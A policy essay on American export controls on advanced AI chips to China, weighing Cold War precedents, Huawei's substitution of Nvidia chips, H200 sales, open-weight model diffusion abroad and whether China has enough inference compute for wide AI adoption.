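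Open-weight models are harder to contain. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. The United States also benefits from the spread of these models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs regarded this as a security risk. On the diffusion view, it also helps American firms become more productive using a foreign invention, although a list of well-known users does not show how common the practice is.

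The monopoly premise therefore looks sound for AI. China has good models after four years of controls, and anyone can download some of them. But the controls' defenders mostly want a lead, which is a more modest aim than a monopoly. Feith, for example, told senators in June 2026 that export controls were important to preserving American advantages.

The size of the gap also doesn't measure the controls' effect, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. In April 2026 testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of compute to a lack of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would have bought fewer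 than their American rivals.

### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom with today's controls on China, and its findings are the main support for the premises that a lead is temporary and that costs grow.

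CoCom probably did delay the Soviet Union. The official who directed the Pentagon's export-control effort estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Even four to six years was a long time for military planners, and it is several times the current American lead in AI models.

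Enforcement weakened as governments and companies sought exceptions, thousands of them each year during the détente of the 1970s. When one supplier broke the rules, it also encouraged others to do the same. The Japanese company Toshiba refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling similar equipment. The machines helped the Soviet navy make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track. The restrictions also expanded from finished products to the knowledge needed to design and make them. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

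Lind and Mastanduno expected the controls on China to expand in the same way under Trump. Trump withdrew the worldwide Framework and allowed H200 sales, but then extended the controls to renting chips abroad. So far, their warning that bargaining would undermine the controls has held up better than their prediction of steady expansion.

Cooperation among suppliers is also harder now than it was in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the resulting delays to stockpile equipment. The United States and its close allies do still control most of the technology in question, which favors the controls as much as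 it did in the Cold War.

The most important difference between the two cases is in diffusion. The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and then struggled to use it. Its factory managers had to meet production quotas, which installing new equipment put at risk. At one chemical plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system did more than CoCom to hold the country back, which fits Ding's account of the Soviet diffusion deficit.

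Lind and Mastanduno think Chinese firms are far better at absorbing foreign technology, and point to their success in solar panels and batteries. This conflicts with Ding's view that China has a diffusion deficit too. If Ding is right, smuggled chips help China's economy less than Washington fears, but stopping them would also achieve less. If Lind and Mastanduno are right, China gains more from every chip it gets and loses more from every chip it is denied. That makes controls that hold more valuable, but firms this capable are also likely to evade controls and adapt to them.

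### Do the controls crowd out adoption policy?

Chip controls cost the government little money. The Commerce Department needs staff to write rules and review licenses, but banning the sale of a chip to China does not use up funds that a community college could have spent on training. The controls could displace adoption policy only by taking up something other than money, such as the attention of Congress or the time of senior officials.

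In the Senate testimony, Ding noted that a 2022 report by the same committee on protecting American innovation had a long section about China's technological rise but never used the words "diffusion" or "adoption." That is good evidence that the committee neglected adoption, but it might have done so even if nobody had proposed restricting chips. Klaassen and McDonald also describe a lack of interest in deployment without attributing it to the controls. Stronger evidence that the controls cause this neglect would be a training program that lost money or political support because officials had turned to export controls, or a comparison showing that governments do less to promote adoption when they restrict more exports.

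The rivalry with China that led to the chip controls has sometimes also led to policies that support adoption. Costigan notes that competition with China was a central motive for the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in 2022, the same year as the first controls. Ding wants the government to fully implement the act's workforce programs.

Other policies hinder adoption more directly than the chip controls do. Research subsidies draw on the same public budget as training, and Ding complains that more research spending is the standard recommendation for any strategic technology. Refusing visas to Chinese graduate students reduces the number of people who might become engineers in the United States. If Washington kept American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, some of them would have to pay more for AI or use less of it. A diffusion theorist has a stronger objection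 to these measures than to the chip controls, unless the controls turn out to do a lot of harm themselves.

### What follows without further facts

If the diffusion view is correct, the United States should not expect a frontier lead to secure long-run economic leadership by itself, and it should support AI adoption whether or not it restricts chips. The theory does not require Washington to lift the controls. An official could accept all of Ding's economic history and still keep them for military reasons, or as a precaution with few drawbacks in case AI develops differently from earlier technologies.

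The case for loosening the controls depends on how long AI takes to have its full economic effect. If it takes forty years, a nine-month delay to China from the controls would be about 2 percent of that period. If it takes five years, the same delay would be 15 percent, and an early advantage could compound if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Ding and Anthropic disagree about which scenario is more likely.

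The diffusion view could even support the controls. Ding considers the adoption of AI most important to growth. If Chinese factories and hospitals need large numbers of advanced chips to run AI every day, a shortage caused by the controls would slow adoption as well as the training of new models.

Finally, the verdict on the controls depends on substitution, meaning how far Chinese chips replace American ones in China. If the controls delay Chinese AI but have little effect on China's chip industry, their main economic cost to the United States is lost sales. If they also lead China to make enough good chips several years sooner, the United States loses those sales and eventually its ability to restrict China's compute.

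## Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10 percent before the October 2022 controls to nearly 50 percent three years later. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, gives these figures in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* and thinks the controls were a major cause. Chen argues that the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" because Chinese companies had to build their own technology or accept defeat. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and that the controls only made Chinese firms use worse chips. If Chen is right, the controls may be widening the United States' compute lead now but will narrow it later.

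### How a ban could help Chinese chipmakers

A ban on selling American chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers customers. A company such as Alibaba would normally prefer Nvidia, whose chips are faster and whose software its engineers already know. When it cannot buy them, Huawei gets an order it would otherwise have lost. The revenue pays for research and new production lines, and a guaranteed market makes it easier for the state and private investors to justify investing more. As a factory makes more chips, its engineers also learn which steps cause defects, and the yield (the proportion of chips that work) tends to rise.

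Software can improve in a similar way. Epoch AI attributes much of the quality of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, to leading AI developers who pushed it to extremes and exposed its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The controls give Chinese developers a reason to keep trying, and Chen points out that DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model for Ascend. Epoch thinks this cycle of use and improvement has only just begun, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

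An essay published by the Asia Society argues instead that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own semiconductors. China has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, with billions more lost to waste and fraud. The controls, it adds, forced Chinese companies to use inferior hardware just as AI was growing rapidly. The essay cites estimates that the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent process at Taiwan's TSMC and has about a third of the yield.

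These accounts are partly compatible because the Chinese government and Chinese companies wanted different things. By 2022 Beijing had been promoting domestic chips for eight years, yet domestic suppliers still had less than a tenth of the AI chip market. AI companies gave up Nvidia after losing access to its best chips, which subsidies had not persuaded them to do, and that supports Chen.

The history of chip manufacturing fits the rival account better. SMIC was already making 7-nanometer chips in 2022, an achievement CSIS describes as far beyond what experts had thought possible, and it must have begun the work before the controls that October. But 2022 is an imperfect starting point because the first Trump administration had already restricted sales of chipmaking machines, and Huawei had responded to losing Google's Android in 2019 by developing its own operating system.

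### What the market shares measure

The research firm IDC has published more recent figures, for the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-center AI chips and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from somewhat more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-center AI chip market falls to 34 percent, shipments down 44 percent"). Four other Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip design unit, together had 19 percent of the market. Eric Xu of Huawei has said that the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) ("The head of Huawei"), but IDC's figures for the first half of the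 year show Nvidia still ahead.

Part of Huawei's gain in share came from Nvidia's decline. A 44 percent fall means Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the same months of 2025. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined shipments rose from about 20 percent to 46 percent. If Huawei had sold no more chips than the year before, its share would still have risen to about 31 percent. The rest of the increase came from growth in Huawei's own sales.

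Beijing's policies also contributed to Nvidia's decline. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) reports that Beijing promotes domestic chips and requires Chinese companies to get approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. The Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that by the time Jensen Huang won permission to sell the H200, Beijing had begun encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and other local firms. The Council on Foreign Relations had judged in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing continued to favor domestic suppliers after Trump approved the H200, which makes that explanation less convincing.

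IDC counts chips, which vary widely in processing power. An H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20, and IDC did not specify which models made up Nvidia's total. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would have about as much processing power as 110,000 H200s. Nvidia's 34 percent could therefore be a small part of the compute sold in China or most of it. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, makes a related distinction between the number of domestic chips in use and the hardware on which developers train their best models.

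### A larger share of too few chips

Chinese suppliers can take over much of their home market while China falls further behind the United States in compute. Suppose that Chinese companies buy 100 units of compute in one year, 10 of them from Chinese suppliers, while American companies buy 400. A few years later, Chinese suppliers sell 60 units at home, the controls limit American sales in China to another 60, and American companies buy 1,600. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has risen from 10 percent to 50 percent, and their sales have grown sixfold. But American companies now buy about 13 times as much compute as Chinese companies, up from 4 times, because the controls held the Chinese market to 120 units while the American market quadrupled.

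Something like this appears to be happening. Epoch converts each company's production into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same processing power.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
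| H100-equivalents, 2028 | about 1 million, with Chinese-made memory only | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's production nearly doubles in 2026 but is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in compute terms, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. Using generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4 percent for 2026, and expected Huawei's share to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The compute gap is much smaller in Rhodium's scenarios because they include chips that Chinese firms import or rent.

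Huawei's main difficulty in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its supply in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes that year, about 510,000 will need stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made ones, and half will use a slower kind of memory. A chip counted as domestic in the market figures may therefore contain parts that China cannot yet replace. When analysts took apart one of Huawei's leading chips of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

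As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. American and allied restrictions keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of SMIC's factories, and Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total production until then. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. At the prices Epoch assumes, Huawei's best 2026 chip offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Chinese chips may therefore be more useful for inference than their processing power suggests.

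The difference is also visible in individual data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the computers inside could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were there. By their estimate, Huawei has about 113,000 Ascend chips running at Horinger, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 H100-equivalents or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

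CSIS has argued that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the Americans. It thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of those used for the largest American training runs at the time. The Horinger data center has that many chips, but the largest American site is now far bigger. China could have larger sites elsewhere, and CSIS expected it to try to hide such sites. However, Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center regions and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger.

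Chinese companies can also avoid the domestic chip shortage by renting computing power from foreign clouds. The South China Morning Post, as summarized by ServerNews, reported in October that China would get the equivalent of 1 million H100s this way in 2026, more than Epoch's estimate of Huawei's production for the year. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it came before the November rule on remote access. If that rule works, some of this demand will shift to Chinese chips, which Huawei cannot yet make in sufficient numbers.

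Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many China can make. So far these limits have kept Chinese production small. The added demand could matter more later, if Chinese toolmakers and memory companies use the orders they receive now to solve their manufacturing problems. Under an optimistic assumption about memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

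That is reassuring to someone who expects AI to decide the contest with China within a few years, but less so on the diffusion view. On that view, most of the economic gains would come after 2030, when a Chinese chip industry that developed under the controls might supply all the chips the country's economy needs.

### Evidence from an earlier export control

Chip production since 2022 has no comparison group because the controls affected the whole industry at once. Economists have instead studied a June 2007 rule that required American exporters to get a license for certain civilian goods if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. Many exporters avoided doubtful sales rather than risk prosecution.

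The draft list covered 77 product categories, but the Commerce Department dropped 18 after reviewing their military importance, the size of American exports and their availability from other countries. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported goods still on the list with firms that had imported only goods that were dropped. They followed the firms until 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between them and for year-to-year changes in each county.

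Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms spent 49.1 percent more on research and development and filed 41.3 percent more patent applications, many of them in fields unrelated to the controlled goods. Private firms accounted for most of the response. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed more than four times as many patent applications in related technologies, but the base was so small that this amounted to about 0.07 extra applications per firm each year.

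The finding on patents is fairly solid. It held when the economists paired each affected firm with a similar one, and the number of patents later granted also rose, which suggests that the firms were not simply copying foreign inventions. The increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant in the paired comparison. The increase in total patents became uncertain under another method, which used a much smaller sample because it required complete records. The result for suppliers is weaker than its size suggests. The economists identified suppliers from tax invoices that began in 2014, so some of these firms may have won their customers because they had already innovated.

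Blanding and Wen (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that restricting critical technologies can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions are meant to stop. Jaya Wen is one of the four economists behind the 2007 study, so the article should not count as an independent finding.

Liu and colleagues also discuss research on other embargoes, which found mixed results. A blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanized cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry. Sanctioned Russian firms did better after 2014 because the state subsidized them, but the export bans that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine harmed Russian companies. State support seems to help, and China provides a great deal of it.

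These results are limited evidence about advanced AI chips. Patents and research budgets measure effort, and in the short run the firms affected in 2007 had sales 3.4 percent lower than those of the comparison group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation raised productivity or lasted. Today's controls also deny Chinese chipmakers much of the equipment they would need to produce millions of chips from a new design. The study makes it likely that the controls have increased Chinese innovation in chips, but it does not show that this innovation has made up for the loss of foreign equipment.

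### Would H200 sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang has complained that export restrictions forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. Those who favor sales argue that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for CUDA, and the work of rewriting it will discourage them from switching. Huawei would then lose both revenue and the demanding users who could help improve its own software, CANN. In their view, sales would also keep the market in American hands and give Washington some continued influence over China's supply of compute.

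DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend shows that dependence on Nvidia's software is real. But selling H200s would hold Huawei back only if they replaced Huawei's chips, and at present they would mostly add to them. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it would lose little revenue when Nvidia returns. Huang's argument is stronger for software, because the most advanced Chinese developers would probably be the first to go back to Nvidia, and Huawei could learn more from them than from its other users.

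The H200s would also be useful to China immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million of them in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing can decide how many to admit, so it can let AI developers have the Nvidia chips they need while reserving other orders for Huawei. Chinese buyers have also seen Washington tighten its rules repeatedly since 2022, so a sensible customer would use the H200s and still prepare for the next ban. Washington's influence would come from the threat of a ban, but carrying it out would again give Huawei a captive market.

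A post on the forum SemiWiki contrasts Huang's position with that of Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*. Miller argues that computing power is one of the few strategic choke points the United States still controls. Epoch's production estimates support this view for the rest of this decade. They give it less support for the 2030s, when the choke point could disappear whether or not Nvidia sells the H200. Miller's position is strongest if the United States can gain something important from its compute lead before then.

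According to the same post, Huang thinks leadership will depend on how broadly AI is adopted across the economy. That is close to Ding's theory, but the case for H200 sales does not follow from it. More Nvidia chips in Chinese data centers would help Chinese factories and hospitals adopt AI, while the direct gain to the United States would be Nvidia's revenue and market share, which matter most in the leading-sector view. The argument about dependence also concerns control over supply chains, a subject on which Ding considers the theory less useful.

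A diffusion theorist who expects the controls to achieve little in the long run could accept the chip sales to China as fairly harmless, but would need a separate argument to show that the sales strengthen America.

### Chinese chips and models in third countries

Chen expects the consequences to extend beyond China. If DeepSeek and Huawei develop chips, models and applications that work well together, they could export them together to developing countries, where low prices matter most, and reduce American influence there. So far, Chinese models have spread abroad much more successfully than Chinese chips.

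*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026), an essay by a Georgetown student fellow, cites RAND research showing that Chinese models' share of global language model use rose from about 3 percent to 13 percent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek gained most in developing countries and in countries with closer ties to China. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that developers have uploaded more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Google's models came second with 83,000.

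Munga argues that African developers are choosing affordable models they can adapt, regardless of nationality. The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model in Uganda, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about as much to train, needed less compute to run and could fit on a phone. It could also handle speech, which is important where many people cannot read. One developer's choice is weak evidence about Africa as a whole, but it shows how easily users can leave an open-weight model. Chinese developers could lose these users to a better American model as quickly as they gained them. Alibaba also earns no usage fee when people run Qwen on their own computers.

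Buying a data center commits a country for longer, and China has achieved little in this area. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence that a Chinese company both owned and operated any large cluster of AI chips outside China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported on September 17 that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that the company had shelved its overseas plans.

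This shortage gives defenders of the controls a reply to Huang. The Asia Society essay argues that selling H200s to Chinese developers would free Huawei's scarce chips for export and give those developers more compute to serve foreign customers. Even if the sales protected Nvidia's position in China, they could then weaken American companies in third countries. Whether Huawei exported the chips would depend on Beijing, which might prefer to keep them for Chinese companies that are still short of compute.

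The American and Chinese "AI stacks" (the full set of chips, cloud services, models and applications) are also less separate than talk of a contest between them suggests. Neither stack is purely national. Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Huawei has used foreign processors and memory. A company in Nairobi can run Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud provider. Alibaba then gains a user, but the American companies earn the revenue.

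Governments may have less freedom to combine products than software developers do. Masoud points out that China offers packages of hardware, cloud services, training and financing, and argues that a country that can't otherwise finance a data center may accept the whole package, along with Chinese practices for controlling data. Such packages are the most plausible way for Chinese substitutes to displace American technology abroad. For now, Huawei has too few chips to supply many of them.

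## Does wide adoption itself require advanced chips?

If wide adoption decides which country gains most from AI, a shortage of chips could hurt China more on the diffusion view than on the leading-sector view. A developer trains a given model once, but a company that uses AI to answer its customers needs chip time for inference every day. Defenders of the controls can therefore accept most of Ding's history and still want to restrict chips.

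Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, made an early version of this argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation from around the end of 2024. Heim thought the controls might matter most after training, once large numbers of Chinese users wanted to run models at the same time. A company with too few chips might serve 1 million people instead of 10 million. It would then collect less data and earn less revenue to spend on chips for its next model.

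Chris Miller, who took part in the same conversation, suggested that this changes the purpose of the controls. Officials who worry about training can name the dangerous system they want to prevent. A limit on inference affects every use of AI, so it is mostly a limit on productivity. That makes it harder to defend as a narrow security measure, but it also means that Ding's theory, which is about economic growth, applies to the controls.

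### Why the H20 mattered

Venkat Somala's *Ban the H20* (2025) turned this argument into a proposal to ban sales of the H20 chip to China. Somala, who had worked for the House select committee on China, argued that Washington had aimed its controls at training and left China well supplied for inference. The rules still allowed sales of the H20, which was better for some kinds of inference than the H100, even though the H100 had more than six times the processing power.

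This is because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the chip has to fetch from memory the model's parameters and cached results for the text so far. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison, so much of the chip sits idle until the data arrives. Somala estimated that chips use about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. The usual limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second.

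Suppose a chip has to read 50 gigabytes for each token. By Somala's figures, an H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, enough to produce at most 80 tokens a second for one user. An H100 could read 3.4 terabytes a second, enough for at most 68 tokens, and its faster arithmetic would not raise that limit. Operators increase total output by serving many users in a batch, because the chip can then read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. But every user needs a separate cache, which grows with the length of the conversation until the memory is full. The H20 had more room for these caches, with 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80.

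Long documents need large caches, and so do agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and keep rereading their earlier work. Somala therefore expected the H20 to be especially useful for the kinds of AI that were about to become important. He also thought delaying a ban would be harmful. Older chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, so any H20s that China bought before a ban would stay useful for years. Somala cited an estimate that Nvidia had made more than 1 million of them in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

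Those hardware figures are out of date. Trump has since allowed sales of the H200, but few of these chips have reached mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia also left Chinese data-center sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). American rules are only part of the reason that Chinese companies lack Nvidia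 chips at home.

Chinese chips are the main alternative. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, expected them to stay significantly behind Nvidia's latest generations in processing power, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. But a weaker chip can also be cheaper, and Epoch found that Huawei's best 2026 chip offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. For inference, then, China may be limited more by how many chips it can make than by their quality. Heim thought American limits on high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's main difficulty in 2026, probably affected deployment more than training.

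### Signs of a shortage in China

When Heim and Miller spoke, China did not obviously need more chips. Miller said renting them reportedly cost less there than in the United States. Somala described clusters that had been partly idle since many companies gave up trying to build their own large models.

Demand has since grown more than a thousandfold. Chinese services processed roughly 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a figure of more than 500 trillion for June 2026. A stockpile bought in 2022 or 2023 can meet little of that increase, which supports Somala's concern about new supply.

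These totals are rough. The full-year forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) works out to about 274 trillion tokens a day. At the June rate, China would reach the forecast's yearly total in 200 days. The two figures probably measure different things.

Several developers have had to ration their services. Zhipu (now Z.ai) capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the earlier number after releasing its GLM-4.7 model, according to the Asia Society essay. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 within days of releasing it. The company said demand had come "close to the limits of our current capacity" (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users found K3 slower than the best American models.

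DeepSeek began restricting its free app and website in mid-November. In app notices, it attributed the limits to a lack of computing power, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) ("Analysis: how Chinese AI labs keep growing under a compute squeeze"). It read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file and ended long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* adds that some people reached a daily limit in less than two hours. The changes may hardly affect light users, but they are a serious problem for someone revising a paper or organizing long documents. A memory shortage would be expected to produce this pattern, because long texts use the most memory.

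Such cases are weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. A popular launch can overwhelm any company for a few days, and a company that is short of chips will naturally cut its free service first. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paid access for developers and free chat. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week before the restrictions drew attention, more than any other model there. Developers who built products on DeepSeek were evidently still getting a great deal of compute.

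Prices have moved in both directions. Zhou (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that Xiaomi cut the price of some models by up to 99 percent in May and that Tencent's cloud service cut DeepSeek prices by up to 97.5 percent in June. But in August, Charlene Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* that leading developers were raising prices. A chip shortage should make tokens more expensive, while better software makes them cheaper, so prices alone don't show whether chips are in short supply.

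DeepSeek's pricing is more informative. In August it began charging half as much outside peak hours, as a company would if it were short of capacity mainly at busy times. It also aims to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, although the equipment lasts about five years. That implies a gross margin of about 83 percent, close to its reported margin of 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026. If Chinese companies could buy as many good chips as they wanted, a competitor would presumably add capacity and undercut DeepSeek. The high margin therefore suggests that chips are scarce, though DeepSeek's unusually efficient software could also explain it.

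### How many chips would wide adoption take?

An illustrative calculation shows roughly when a chip shortage would begin to limit adoption at work. The number of chips required is the number of tokens workers use in a day divided by the number one chip can supply in a day. If a chip serves 1,000 tokens a second across all its users and is busy half the time, because people tend to work during the same hours, it supplies 43.2 million tokens a day.

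Suppose 100 million workers each use 20,000 tokens a day chatting with AI. The total is 2 trillion tokens a day, which takes about 46,000 chips. If agents instead use 1 million tokens a day for each worker, the total is 100 trillion tokens a day, which takes about 2.3 million chips, or 50 times as many.

The result also depends heavily on throughput, the number of tokens a chip serves each second. The last column below shows how many tokens each of the 100 million workers could use in a day if 1 million chips served them.

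| Tokens a second per chip | Chips for chat | Chips for agents | Daily tokens per worker from 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 330,000 | 16.5 million | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 2.3 million | 430,000 |
| 5,000 | 9,300 | 460,000 | 2.2 million |

The lowest throughput comes from a test of Kimi K3, a very large model. An Nvidia distributor ran it on a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's best chips. Zhou reports that the server read 4.05 million tokens in an hour and wrote the same number. That is about 140 written tokens a second per chip. The 5,000 figure is an assumption meant to represent a much smaller or much more efficient model.

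Whether China has enough computing capacity depends on these differences. Official figures in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) ("Over 140 trillion a day: China's token economy emerges as a new growth engine") put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) at the end of June 2026. If officials measured it at 16-bit precision, a common standard, that equals the processing power of about 2.2 million H100s. Some of that capacity is needed for training, and much of it is probably older hardware, so 1 million good chips for inference is a reasonable guess. With that many, China could give 100 million workers a chat assistant even if they all used a model as demanding as K3. Giving them all agents would require models more than 16 times as efficient as K3.

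If China processed 500 trillion tokens a day in June, it was already using five times as many as the 100 million workers with agents in this example. Even with the whole national capacity in use, each H100-equivalent would have had to process about 2,600 tokens a second, day and night. The count may be inflated, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but the average token probably also takes much less compute than the example assumes. Agents read far more than they write, and a chip can process input text in parallel, or reuse stored results if the same text has been processed before. A million tokens that a small model reads while sorting customer complaints take far less compute than a million that K3 writes. China could therefore have plenty of compute for tasks like sorting complaints but too little for tasks that need K3 to write a lot.

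For most employers, a shortage would mean a high price. Zhou calculates that, at the market rate for renting a B300, using K3 to read a million tokens and write a million more would cost about $17.70 in chip rental. An agent that read half a million tokens and wrote half a million every day would cost almost $9 a day. A software company might gladly pay that for an engineer's assistant, but a clothing factory would probably choose a cheaper model or go without one rather than pay it for every clerk.

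### Small models and factory data

China might also get large benefits from AI that needs few advanced chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and describes two self-reinforcing processes. In the first, Chinese developers publish open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the improvements help everyone build the next versions. In the second, factories and logistics companies use the adapted models. This gives them data that nobody can collect from the internet, which improves the models.

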